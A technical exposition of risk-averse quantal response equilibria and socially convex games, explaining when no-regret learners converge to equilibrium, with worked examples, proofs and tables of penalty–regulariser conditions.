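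By Jensen's inequality, the aggregate cost is never higher than the action-dependent one, and the two are equal for a pure strategy. The aggregate player therefore never regards the same situation as riskier than the action-dependent player does. Mazumdar and colleagues describe aggregate risk aversion as "more conservative", which can't be true of the cost.

In some games, action-dependent and aggregate players behave differently. If the partner goes to A with probability 0.6, an action-dependent player goes to A for certain. An aggregate player goes there with probability about 0.60. This reduces the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.52, but the player's average payoff is then 0.60 or 0.40, depending on where the partner goes, instead of 1 or 0.

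Neither form is more conservative in general, because in other games the comparison is reversed. Suppose the partner tosses a fair coin and the player can also stay at home for a certain payoff of 0.4. The action-dependent player stays at home, because going out is worth only 0.28. The aggregate player prefers to go out and toss a coin, which it values at 0.5, even though the payoff is 0 half the time.

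### Why an equilibrium exists

Rosen's existence theorem for convex games has three requirements, and aggregate risk aversion meets each of them.

1. Each strategy set must be compact and convex. Sets of probability vectors are.
2. Each cost must be convex in the player's own strategy. For a fixed p, the bracket in f_i is linear in π_i, because the penalty does not involve π_i, and a supremum of linear functions is convex. Mazumdar and colleagues cite the convexity of D at this point, but the step works without it.
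3. Each cost must be continuous in everyone's strategies. If D is continuous in both arguments, the maximum over p is continuous as well. The Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't continuous, since it is infinite when p includes an action that the opponent never plays, but the closed form above shows that the entropic cost is continuous anyway.

The action-dependent cost is linear in the player's own strategy, so the argument covers it too.

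### Players who dislike their own randomising

The second requirement depends on treating the player's own randomising differently from the opponents'. If ρ applied to the whole payoff distribution, including the effect of the player's own randomising, then changing π_i would change the distribution that ρ evaluates, and the cost might not be convex in π_i.

Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, study players who dislike all randomness. They use a zero-sum game by Vincent Crawford in which the row player wins 1 at top left, r at bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Let r = 2, and suppose the row player maximises expectation minus variance. When the two rows are equally good for the row player, their expected payoffs differ, so randomising between them adds variance and is worse than playing either one. The row player therefore never mixes. If the row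 player plays top, the column player plays right. The row player then switches to bottom, the column player switches to left, and the row player returns to top, so the game has no equilibrium.

Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that in almost every game, players for whom a mixture is always worse than the average of its parts play only pure strategies in equilibrium. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium, so they have no equilibrium with such players. Deciding whether a given two-player game has an equilibrium with such players is NP-complete, which is stronger evidence of difficulty than PPAD-completeness. The proof turns a logical formula into a game whose equilibria correspond to the assignments that satisfy the formula. If no assignment satisfies it, the players are left playing a version of Crawford's game, which has no equilibrium.

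Expectation minus variance is not a convex risk measure, as the lottery ticket showed. (Fiat and Papadimitriou call it convex, but they mean convex in the probabilities.) Equilibria can also fail to exist under conditional value-at-risk, which is a convex risk measure. Mavronicolas and Monien (2017), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that for every level α some two-player game has no equilibrium, and that deciding whether one exists is strongly NP-hard.

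The entropic measure escapes. A player with entropic aversion to all randomness has the cost

(1/τ) log Σ_a Σ_j π_1(a)π_2(j) exp(−τR_1(a, j)).

The logarithm is increasing, so minimising this cost is the same as minimising the double sum, which is linear in π_1. The players therefore act like ordinary expected-utility maximisers, and Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium. This risk measure doesn't need the exemption for a player's own randomising, although the exemption is needed to guarantee existence for all convex risk measures.

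### Whether the exemption is plausible

Mazumdar and colleagues defend the exemption as common practice in work on single decision-makers facing risk. Other game theorists make it too. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, Liu (2026) averages over all the players' randomising and applies the risk measure only to uncertainty about their private information. In *Distributionally Robust Games via Coherent Risk Measures*, Gangwani and Sinha (2026) give an example with uncertain payoffs in which a cautious player values either pure action at 0.3 and an even mixture of the two at 0.5.

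The exemption is hard to believe when the game is played only once. A player who leaves home and tosses a coin to choose between A and B will receive either 0 or 1, and the average of 1/2 does not compensate them for missing their partner.

The exemption makes more sense if the players meet many times and are mainly uncertain about how often the partner goes to each place. A player's own coin tosses then average out, but a mistaken belief about the partner's habits does not. On this reading, τ measures how much players distrust their own estimates more than how much they dislike a variable income. The exemption also suits players who divide something, such as traffic over several routes, instead of choosing at random.

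Exempting a player's own randomness from risk aversion is harder to defend if that randomness comes from mistakes, because the player then ignores their own mistakes while guarding against their opponents'.

### How this differs from concave utility

Economists usually represent risk aversion by a concave utility function v, so that each extra pound is worth less than the one before. Replacing the payoffs R_i in a game with v(R_i) gives another finite game between expected-utility maximisers. If the payoffs are already utilities, they include this kind of risk aversion, and τ adds a separate attitude towards the opponents' play.

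The two models sometimes coincide. *Finding equilibria* (2025) explains that the entropic measure is built from exponential utility. Without noise, an action-dependent entropic player uses only actions that minimize Σ_j π_2(j) exp(−τR_1(a, j)), which are exactly the best replies of a player with the utility function −exp(−τR).

With aggregate risk aversion, by contrast, a player in the meeting game strictly prefers a mixture to either place when the partner goes to A with probability 0.6. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to all of its actions, because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of theirs.

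### Why risk aversion alone does not make equilibria tractable

Risk aversion can remove structure that makes a game easy to solve. Mazumdar and colleagues consider a two-player zero-sum game in which player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Both players have aggregate entropic risk aversion, with τ_1 = 10 and any positive τ_2.

Suppose player 2 chooses the first action with probability 0.3, and player 1 raises the probability of that action from 0.2 to 0.4. Player 1's expected payoff falls from 0.62 to 0.54, and player 2's rises by the same amount. But player 1's risk-averse cost also falls, from −0.32 to −0.49, because the payoff now depends less on what player 2 does. With τ_2 = 1, player 2's cost falls from 0.63 to 0.56. Both players prefer the change, which is impossible in a zero-sum game, so the usual linear programming method no longer applies.

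Mazumdar and colleagues cite *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) to show that risk aversion is not sufficient for tractability. That paper proves that computing a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-player zero-sum games with uncertain payoffs. The proof converts an arbitrary game with payoff matrices A and B into a game of this kind. It first subtracts a constant from all payoffs so that no entry of A + B is positive, then chooses a matrix r with A ≤ r ≤ −B. The new game is zero-sum, with payoffs r and −r, but player 1 fears that each payoff could be as low as the entry in A, and player 2 fears the same about B. Since each entry can vary independently, both players plan for the lowest value of every entry, and so they play as they would in the original game.

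This theorem is about uncertain payoffs and not about opponents' play, but similar arguments work for the entropic measure:

- In the action-dependent form, take any two-player game, rescale its payoffs V to lie between −2 and −1, and set R = −(1/τ) log(−V). Then −exp(−τR) = V, so the risk-averse equilibria with payoffs R are the Nash equilibria of the original game. Finding them is PPAD-hard for every fixed τ.
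- In the aggregate form with payoffs between 0 and 1, the risk-averse cost exceeds the expected cost by at most τ/8 (Hoeffding's lemma). Every risk-averse equilibrium is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium with error at most τ/8. As with low-noise QRE, this makes it PPAD-hard to find when τ shrinks like a power of 1/N, where N is the number of actions. Keeping τ fixed and shrinking the payoffs has the same effect.

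So no level of risk aversion alone guarantees tractability in every game. Risk aversion doesn't necessarily make equilibria harder to compute either, since Lanzetti and colleagues prove that their robust equilibria are in PPAD, like Nash equilibria. Some earlier work on learning with risk-averse players obtained guarantees by assuming that the risk-adjusted game was zero-sum or monotone.

### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

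Mazumdar and colleagues combine risk aversion with noisy choice by adding the regulariser from quantal response equilibrium to the risk-averse cost:

f_i(π) = sup_p [−π_iᵀR_i p − (1/τ_i)D_i(p, π_−i)] + ε_iν_i(π_i).

From here on, f_i denotes this full cost. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a Nash equilibrium of the game with these costs.

Adding the regulariser keeps each cost convex in the player's own strategy, so at least one RQE always exists. (The log-barrier is infinite at the boundary of the strategy set, but players never choose strategies near it.) With the entropic measure, an RQE becomes an ordinary QRE as τ_i goes to 0. Setting ε_i = 0 removes the noise but keeps the risk aversion. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows that RQE strictly generalises existing distributionally robust equilibria,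 in which players prepare for the worst distribution in a given set.

The meeting game with stakes c = 4 and entropy noise ε = 1 has three QRE. If both players also have aggregate entropic risk aversion with τ = 1/2, the only RQE is the one in which both toss a fair coin. A player who leans towards A has more to lose if the partner goes to B, so the imagined adversary puts more weight on B, which pushes the player back towards even odds.

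## Socially convex games and no-regret learning

Noisy, risk-averse players always have an equilibrium, but they may not be able to find it. In general, no-regret play approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium. *On the convergence of regret minimization dynamics in concave games* (Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav, 2009) identified a class of games in which no-regret players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

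### The definition

Even-Dar and co-authors worked with payoffs and called these games socially concave. With costs, "convex" and "concave" swap places. A game in which each player i picks x_i from a compact convex set is socially convex if it meets two conditions:

- Convex total: for some weights λ_i > 0 that sum to 1, the weighted total cost Σ_i λ_i f_i(x) is convex in the whole profile x.
- Concavity in others' strategies: for every fixed x_i, the cost f_i(x_i, x_−i) is concave in x_−i.

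If the weighted sum of the players' costs is convex, replacing everyone's fluctuating play with its average never raises that sum on average. If each player's cost is concave in the others' strategies, a player who keeps a fixed strategy has an average cost no higher when the others fluctuate than when they play their average strategies.

Together the conditions imply that each cost is convex in the player's own strategy. To see this, write

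λ_i f_i = Σ_j λ_j f_j − Σ_{j≠i} λ_j f_j.

The full sum is convex in x, and so in x_i. For every other player j, the cost f_j is concave in x_i, because x_i is the strategy of one of j's opponents, so −f_j is convex in x_i. Player i's cost is therefore convex in x_i, which makes every socially convex game a convex game. If the costs are continuous, the game has an equilibrium by Rosen's theorem.

Cournot competition is a standard example from economics. Each firm chooses a quantity q_i, the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, and production costs c_i(q_i) are convex. Firm i's cost is c_i(q_i) − q_i(a − bQ), which is linear in the rivals' quantities. With equal weights, the weighted sum of the firms' costs is proportional to Σ_i c_i(q_i) − aQ + bQ², which is convex.

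Sometimes the players' weights must differ. Suppose bidders share a communication link in proportion to their bids w_i, and bidder i values the whole link at α_i. Bidder i's cost is w_i − α_i w_i/Σ_j w_j. For a fixed w_i, the bidder's share is a convex function of the rivals' total bid, so the cost is concave in their bids. Because the shares sum to 1, weights proportional to 1/α_i make the weighted sum of costs proportional to Σ_i w_i/α_i − 1, which is linear in the bids and therefore convex.

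*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) studies web publishers who edit their documents to attract readers from a search engine but dislike moving far from their original versions. Publisher i receives a share g(d_i)/Σ_j g(d_j) of the readers, where d_i is the distance between the document and what readers want. The engine's designer chooses the decreasing function g. The shares sum to 1, so the total cost is convex for any g. If g is concave, each publisher's share is also convex in the rivals' documents, and the game is socially convex. For any g that is not concave, Madmon and colleagues construct a game that isn't even convex. A designer who wants publishers to reach an equilibrium through no-regret learning should therefore choose a concave g. In the paper's simulations, concave functions that made the ranking less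 sensitive to content left publishers better off and readers worse off, and slowed convergence.

### Zero-sum, convex, smooth and potential games

Social convexity overlaps with several better-known classes. In the table, C(x) is the sum of all players' costs.

| Class | Defining property | A socially convex member | A member that is not socially convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | C(x) = 0 | Matching pennies | The meeting game with a banker |
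| Convex | Each cost is convex in the player's own strategy | Cournot competition | The meeting game |
| Smooth | C ≥ 0 and Σ_i f_i(x*_i, x_−i) ≤ A·C(x*) + B·C(x) for all x and x*, with B < 1 | Two drivers on two roads | Two players who each pay x² + y² |
| Potential | A single function Φ changes by as much as f_i whenever only player i changes strategy | Cournot competition | The meeting game |

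In the meeting game, both players have the cost −c(2xy − x − y + 1). The game has a potential because the two costs are identical. It is not socially convex, because the graph of the cost is a saddle and so no positive multiple of it is convex. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, is socially convex but has no potential. Its best replies form a cycle, so a potential Φ would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value.

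Every two-player zero-sum game is socially convex, since the total cost is zero and each player's expected cost is linear in the other's strategy. Nadav's doctoral thesis, which contains the full theory, claims this for all zero-sum games, but the claim can fail with three players. If we add to the meeting game a banker who has no choices and pays the other two players their winnings, the costs sum to zero. But the banker's cost is 2c(2xy − x − y + 1), another saddle, so it isn't concave in the others' strategies.

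The two drivers each split one unit of traffic between two roads where the delay equals the load. The total cost is the sum of the squared loads, which is convex, and each driver's cost is linear in the other's traffic. The game is also smooth, with A = 2 and B = 1/4. Smoothness limits the total cost of no-regret play to A/(1 − B) times the lowest possible total, plus a term that goes to zero as the regrets do. This factor is 8/3 for the drivers. Social convexity gives a stronger result here, because average costs approach the equilibrium costs, which have the lowest possible total. But smoothness also covers games where no-regret averages need not approach an equilibrium. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists congestion games, facility games and second-price auctions among the smooth games.

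### Why average play is an equilibrium

Suppose the players of a socially convex game play x^1, …, x^T. Let x̄ be the average profile, v_j player j's average cost and r_j = Reg_j(T)/T the average regret. Let b_j be player j's best reply to x̄_−j, and let m_j = f_j(b_j, x̄_−j) be the cost it achieves. The theorem is that player i can gain at most

Σ_j λ_j r_j / λ_i

by deviating from x̄.

1. By the definition of regret, v_j ≤ (1/T) Σ_t f_j(b_j, x^t_−j) + r_j, because b_j is one of the fixed strategies that regret allows for.
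2. Concavity in others' strategies gives (1/T) Σ_t f_j(b_j, x^t_−j) ≤ f_j(b_j, x̄_−j) = m_j. Hence v_j ≤ m_j + r_j.
3. Convexity of the total gives Σ_j λ_j f_j(x̄) ≤ Σ_j λ_j v_j.
4. Combining these, Σ_j λ_j [f_j(x̄) − m_j] ≤ Σ_j λ_j r_j.

Each bracket in step 4 is the most player j could gain by deviating from x̄, so none is negative. Player i's term alone is therefore at most the right-hand side, and dividing by λ_i gives the theorem.

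The players don't need to know the weights or each other's costs, and each can use a different no-regret method. Their average costs also approach their costs at x̄. Step 2 shows that v_j exceeds f_j(x̄) by at most r_j, and step 3 then shows that no player's average cost can be much lower than f_j(x̄).

The theorem shows that the error at x̄ goes to zero, but x̄ itself may not converge. If all costs are zero, for example, every profile is an equilibrium and the average can keep changing forever.

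### What breaks without each condition

In the meeting game, each player's cost is concave in the other's strategy, but the total cost is not convex. Suppose the players go together to A twice and then to B once, and repeat this pattern. Each has an average cost of −c, whereas always going to A would cost −2c/3, so neither has any regret. Their average strategy is to go to A with probability 2/3. If both played this strategy independently, each would have a cost of −5c/9 and could gain c/9 by always going to A. More rounds do not reduce this gain. Step 3 fails because the total cost is −2c in every round but −10c/9 at the average profile.

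With the banker included, the total is convex, but the banker's payment is not concave in the other players' strategies. The same play still leaves nobody with regret, since the banker has no alternatives, and the other two can still gain c/9. The error is now in step 2, because the banker pays 2c in every round but would pay only 10c/9 at the average profile.

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary for learning to work. If the value of a share of the link is logarithmic instead of linear, no choice of weights makes the bidders' total cost convex. Yet in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) used a condition on the players' gradients to prove that gradient descent converges to this game's unique equilibrium.

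### Coarse correlated equilibria collapse to Nash equilibria

The proof does not depend on the order of the rounds, so an expectation under any coarse correlated equilibrium can replace the average over time. The regrets are then at most zero, and the mean profile is an exact Nash equilibrium. In a finite game the mean profile consists of the players' marginal distributions, so if each player draws independently from their own marginal, they reach a Nash equilibrium with the same expected costs. This extends the earlier result for two-player zero-sum games to all socially convex games.

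The coarse correlated equilibrium may still involve correlation. For example, a referee in rock–paper–scissors could pick each of the six pairs of different moves with equal probability. Each player wins half the time and would do no better on average with a fixed move, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players never tie, whereas in the only Nash equilibrium they tie a third of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the two kinds of equilibrium match only in their marginals and expected payoffs, although *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) states that they are equal.

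### How many rounds it takes

In gradient descent, each player takes a small step in the direction that lowers their own cost fastest, then moves to the nearest allowed strategy if the step leaves the strategy set. Let D be the diameter of that set and G the largest possible gradient. Ben Mazziane and colleagues cite a regret bound of GD√T over T rounds for a fixed step size of D/(G√T). With n players and equal weights, the theorem then gives an error of at most nGD/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes at most (nGD/ε)² rounds.

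Suppose two Cournot firms face the price 1 − Q, have no production costs, and each choose an output between 0 and 1/2. The gradient of firm i's negative profit is −1 + 2q_i + q_j, so G = 1 and D = 1/2, and the error is at most 1/√T. In equilibrium each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01, or 9% of that profit, after 10,000 rounds, and half that error after 40,000. If the firms don't know T in advance, they can use shrinking steps of D/(G√t). This raises the regret bound by half, so an error of 0.01 requires 22,500 rounds instead of 10,000.

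The firms can learn much faster by using the curvature of their costs. Each cost has second derivative 2 in the firm's own output, so steps of 1/(2t) in round t keep regret after T rounds below (1 + log T)/2. Reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 764 rounds. Noisy choice can help in the same way, because a regulariser such as negative entropy adds curvature to a player's cost.

The guarantee is weaker for players with smaller weights. If two bidders value the link at 1 and 10, their weights are 10/11 and 1/11. The first can gain at most r_1 + r_2/10, and the second at most 10r_1 + r_2. The second bound is ten times the first, but the second bidder also values the link ten times as much.

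Regret can grow more slowly than √T when all players use a method designed for the purpose. Farina and colleagues give a method with regret of order log T in every convex game. For finite games with payoffs between 0 and 1, *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) gives a method that keeps each player's regret below a constant, so the error falls like 1/T. The constant is about 366 for two players with two actions each, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the target error is very small. In two-player zero-sum games, the sum of the players' average regrets equals the sum of what they could gain by deviating from x̄. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) uses this identity to show that when both players have N actions, no deterministic method can guarantee an error that falls faster than (log N)/T.

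### Averages converge, but play may cycle

Nadav gives an example with the two drivers. On odd days Alice sends all her traffic down the first road and Bob sends all his down the second, and on even days they swap. Each has a cost of 1 every day. The best fixed plan is to split traffic evenly, which also has an average cost of 1, so neither has any regret. (The thesis puts the cost of this plan at 5/4, but its own formula gives 1.) The average profile is the equilibrium, in which both drivers split evenly, but they never play it.

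These drivers follow an artificial rule. Each keeps alternating as long as the other does and otherwise switches to a standard no-regret method. But ordinary learning methods also fail to settle, even in matching pennies, as *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* notes. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) stresses that regret bounds do not determine whether play stabilises. This matters little for computing an equilibrium, because the average of play is the answer, but it matters more for predicting what players will do next. Convergence of play itself requires stronger conditions or other algorithms.

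Without low regret, players' average costs can differ from their equilibrium costs even when their average profile is the equilibrium. Suppose three drivers each send one unit of traffic, all start on the first road, and each best-replies to the previous day's traffic. They then all switch roads every day. Their average profile is again the equilibrium, but each has an average cost of 3 instead of 3/2. In Cournot competition with linear costs and four or more firms, best replies can move further and further from equilibrium, although the averages under no-regret learning converge to it.

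### Terms that depend only on others

Adding a term h_i(x_−i) to player i's cost shifts the cost of each of the player's strategies equally, so best replies and equilibria stay the same. Regret also stays the same, because the term appears both in the cost the player incurred and in the cost of every fixed alternative. Methods that use only regrets or the gradient in the player's own strategy therefore produce the same play.

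Such a term can nevertheless create or destroy social convexity. Gemp and Mahadevan (2017), in *Online Monotone Games*, give two games that differ only in this way. In one the costs are x² − 1 and y² + x + y − 1, and the game is socially convex. In the other, the first player's cost also includes y² − 1 and the second player's includes x² − 1. Each cost is now convex in the other player's strategy, so the game is not socially convex, although both players have the same incentives as before. (Monotonicity, a condition on the players' own gradients, is unaffected.)

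The theorem's bound on deviations therefore holds whenever some choice of these terms makes a game socially convex. The result about average costs doesn't carry over, because the average of an added term can differ from its value at the average profile. No such terms can make the meeting game socially convex, because the pattern A, A, B would still leave the players without regret and its average would still not be an equilibrium.

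Changing one player's cost to make it concave in another's strategy can stop the sum of the costs from being convex. Let x lie between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1, with costs f_1 = x² + xy² and f_2 = ky². The first cost is convex in y, so the game is not socially convex. Subtracting y² from f_1 makes it concave in y, but also removes y² from the sum, leaving x² + xy² + (k − 1)y². This sum is convex if k ≥ 2, so the modified game is socially convex when the second player's own cost has enough curvature. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, the noise in the players' choices can supply that curvature.

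## The condition under which risk-averse quantal response equilibria can be learned

Enough curvature in one player's cost function can make up for a lack of it in another's. Mazumdar and colleagues use this fact to prove their main theorem. They turn a two-player game into a four-player game and show that the larger game is socially convex, whatever the payoffs, if the players' noise and risk aversion are together large enough. Players who use no-regret learning algorithms can then find a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) by averaging their play.

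### The adversaries become players

The risk-averse cost f_i contains a maximum over the imagined adversary's choice p_i, which makes it awkward to analyse. Mazumdar and colleagues remove the maximum by letting each adversary play. Player i still chooses π_i but now minimises

J_i = −π_iᵀR_i p_i − (1/τ_i)D_i(p_i, π_−i) + ε_iν_i(π_i),

and adversary i chooses p_i to minimise

K_i = π_iᵀR_i p_i + (1/τ_i)D_i(p_i, π_−i) − ξ_iν_−i(π_−i).

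The number ξ_i ≥ 0 can take any value for now. Its term does not contain p_i, so it does not affect the adversary's best reply or regret. It is needed only for the proof.

In this game, player i responds to the real opponent only through the adversary, which the penalty keeps close to π_−i. The gradient of J_i in π_i is −R_ip_i + ε_i∇ν_i(π_i), which depends only on the adversary's choice and the player's own strategy. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, call this a partial zero-sum structure because each player is in conflict only with their own adversary. To run the game, each player simulates that adversary, which requires the player's own payoffs and the opponent's strategy but not the opponent's payoffs.

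The equilibria of the larger game match the RQE of the original. Suppose (π*, p*) is a Nash equilibrium of the four-player game. Adversary i has no better choice than p*_i, so J_i(π*, p*) equals the maximum over p_i, which is f_i(π*). If player i switches to some π′_i, then

f_i(π*) = J_i(π*, p*) ≤ J_i(π′_i, π*_−i, p*) ≤ f_i(π′_i, π*_−i).

The first inequality holds because player i is also playing a best reply, and the second because f_i is a maximum over all adversaries. So π* is an RQE.

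For the other direction, take an RQE π*. J_i is convex in π_i and concave in p_i, so the minimax theorem gives a p*_i for which neither player i nor adversary i can gain by deviating. Mazumdar and colleagues take p*_i to be any maximiser of J_i at π*. This works when the maximiser is unique, as it is for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but if there are several, player i may be able to gain by deviating against some of them.

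### The two-player theorem

Adding a player's cost to their adversary's cost gives

J_i + K_i = ε_iν_i(π_i) − ξ_iν_−i(π_−i).

The payoffs and the penalty both cancel, so the total cost depends only on the regularisers. This is why the theorem can hold for every game.

Social convexity also requires each cost to be concave in everyone else's strategies. Player i's cost J_i depends on the others' choices p_i and π_−i, but not on the second adversary's choice. The payoff term is linear in p_i, so J_i is concave in the pair (p_i, π_−i) if D_i is jointly convex, meaning convex in both arguments together. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) observe in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* that nearly all common measures of distance between probability distributions have this property.

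For adversary i, the others choose π_i, which enters K_i linearly, and π_−i, which enters through

(1/τ_i)D_i(p_i, π_−i) − ξ_iν_−i(π_−i).

The penalty is convex in π_−i, but the condition requires concavity. Subtracting enough of the opponent's regulariser corrects this. The curvature threshold ξ*_i is the smallest ξ_i that makes the resulting expression concave in π_−i for every p_i. It depends on the penalty, the regulariser and τ_i, but not on the payoffs.

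Now set ξ_i = ξ*_i, and give weight λ_1 to the first player and their adversary and λ_2 to the second pair. The weighted total cost is

(λ_1ε_1 − λ_2ξ*_2)ν_1(π_1) + (λ_2ε_2 − λ_1ξ*_1)ν_2(π_2).

The regularisers are convex, so the total is convex if neither coefficient is negative. That requires

ξ*_2/ε_1 ≤ λ_1/λ_2 ≤ ε_2/ξ*_1,

and some ratio of weights fits between these bounds exactly when

ε_1ε_2 ≥ ξ*_1ξ*_2.

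Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the four-player game is socially convex if the penalties are jointly convex. The mean profile of every coarse correlated equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium, and the two original players' part of it is an RQE. The theorem gives a way to find an RQE but doesn't rule out others.

The result degrades gracefully when learning stops early. Let r_j be player j's average regret and s_j the average regret of adversary j. At the average profile, f_i exceeds J_i by what adversary i could still gain. Player i, by deviating, can bring f_i below that value of J_i by at most what player i could gain in the four-player game. The averaging theorem bounds the weighted sum of all four gains, so player i can lower f_i by at most

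[λ_1(r_1 + s_1) + λ_2(r_2 + s_2)]/λ_i.

With equal weights, this is the sum of the four average regrets.

### Learning without the adversaries

The four-player game is convenient but not necessary, because the original game with costs f_1 and f_2 is socially convex under the same condition.

For a fixed π_i, J_i is jointly concave in p_i and π_−i. Maximising a jointly concave function over one argument leaves a function that is concave in the other, so f_i is concave in the opponent's strategy.

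The argument for the total uses the function f_i − ε_iν_i(π_i) + ξ*_iν_−i(π_−i), which is the cost without its noise term plus a multiple of the opponent's regulariser. For fixed p_i, this is a linear function of π_i plus a function of π_−i that is convex by the definition of ξ*_i. Taking the maximum over p_i preserves convexity. The weighted sum of f_1 and f_2 equals a weighted sum of these convex functions plus the same two regulariser terms as before, with the same coefficients.

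Each player can therefore run a no-regret method on f_i itself. This is easy with the entropic risk measure, because f_i has a closed form. Simulating an adversary helps when the maximum has no closed form.

### Which penalties fit which regularisers

The usefulness of the theorem depends on ξ* being finite. Mazumdar and colleagues compute it for two pairings.

Take the KL penalty, Σ_j p_j log(p_j/π_j), with the log-barrier, −Σ_j log π_j. The second derivative of (1/τ)D − ξν with respect to π_j is

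(p_j/τ − ξ)/π_j².

This is never positive if ξ ≥ 1/τ. A smaller ξ fails when the adversary puts probability 1 on an action that the opponent almost never plays, so the smallest value that works is ξ* = 1/τ.

The second pairing uses the reverse KL divergence, Σ_j π_j log(π_j/p_j), with negative entropy. This penalty equals negative entropy, Σ_j π_j log π_j, minus a term linear in π. So (1/τ)D − ξν is (1/τ − ξ) times negative entropy plus a linear term, and again ξ* = 1/τ. Unlike the KL adversary, the reverse KL adversary can put weight on actions the opponent never plays, so a player with this penalty would worry about a pedestrian even if the pedestrian is certain to wait.

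For both pairings the condition becomes

ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 ≥ 1,

or ετ ≥ 1 for two identical players.

The condition fails when the penalty is KL and the regulariser is negative entropy. This is the pairing most readers would expect, and it combines the standard entropic risk measure with logit noise. The penalty's curvature in π_j is p_j/(τπ_j²), while the regulariser's is 1/π_j, so no fixed multiple of the regulariser can offset the penalty near the boundary. Suppose there are two actions and the adversary puts probability 1 on an action that the opponent plays with probability x. Concavity then requires ξ ≥ (1 − x)/(τx), which is 9/τ at x = 0.1, 99/τ at x = 0.01, and grows without bound as x goes to 0.

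Logit players never reach the boundary, so one could restrict them to the probabilities they can choose. In the meeting game with stakes c, those lie between 1/(1 + e^(c/ε)) and 1 minus that number. On this range ξ = e^(c/ε)/τ is enough, and two identical players satisfy the condition if ετ ≥ e^(c/ε). The condition then depends on the stakes again, and the τ it requires grows exponentially with c. With c = 4 and ε = 1, τ must be at least about 55.

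When the threshold is infinite, this proof fails, but learning may still succeed. The gap matters in practice because the theorem doesn't cover the AI agents in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026). Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues train those agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and use KL with entropy partly because it needs few changes to existing code.

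The same calculation works for other pairings. In the table, ‖p − π‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance.

| Penalty | Regulariser | ξ* | Condition for two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Log-barrier | 1/τ | ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 ≥ 1 |
| Reverse KL | Negative entropy | 1/τ | ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 ≥ 1 |
| Reverse KL | Log-barrier | 1/(2τ) | ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 ≥ 1/4 |
| ½‖p − π‖² | Negative entropy | 1/(2τ) | ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 ≥ 1/4 |
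| KL | Negative entropy | Infinite | None |
| ‖p − π‖ | Either | Infinite | None |

The last row shows that joint convexity is not enough. Distance without the square is jointly convex, but it has a kink where p = π, and subtracting a smooth function can't make a kink concave. Someone who wants logit noise can use reverse KL or squared distance instead. The log-barrier's gradient is unbounded near the edge of the strategy set, which is a practical drawback because standard regret bounds assume bounded gradients.

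### What the condition demands of players

When both players have low noise, the condition ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 ≥ 1 requires high risk aversion. If both have ε = 0.1, for example, it holds when both have τ = 10. The condition constrains only the product, so one player can be close to an ordinary expected-payoff maximiser if the other is far from one. If ε_1 = τ_1 = 0.1, then ε_2τ_2 must be at least 100.

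The product of noise and risk aversion does not depend on the units of payoff, because noise ε is measured in units of payoff and risk aversion τ in the inverse of those units. If all payoffs grow by a factor k, dividing them by k recovers the original game, with noise ε/k and risk aversion kτ. Higher stakes therefore make the same players less noisy and more risk-averse by the same factor. In quantal response equilibrium, no risk aversion offsets the fall in relative noise, which is why no fixed ε could work.

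In a variant of the meeting game, each person has a different favourite place. Each player gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 if they don't meet. Both players have reverse KL penalties, entropy noise and ε = τ = 1, so they satisfy the condition exactly.

| Payoffs for meeting | Probability of going to one's own favourite |
|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.51 |
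| 2 and 1 | 0.52 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.38 |
| 200 and 100 | 0.34 |

At low stakes, noise dominates and the players go to each place about half the time. At high stakes, they approach the maximin strategy, which is to go to one's favourite only a third of the time. That strategy gives the same average payoff wherever the other person goes. Their play isn't close to a Nash equilibrium, because with payoffs of 20 and 10, each player earns 7.1 on average but could earn 12.4 by always going to their favourite.

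These are the two easy extremes: noisy maximin play as τ_i goes to infinity, and uniform play as ε_i does. Either way, player i stops responding to the opponent, and the opponent then faces a simple optimisation problem. Zhang and Mazumdar read the condition as a smooth interpolation between these cases. (By a different argument, they also lower the bound on ε_1ε_2τ_1τ_2 from 1 to 1/16 for Mazumdar and colleagues' two pairings.)

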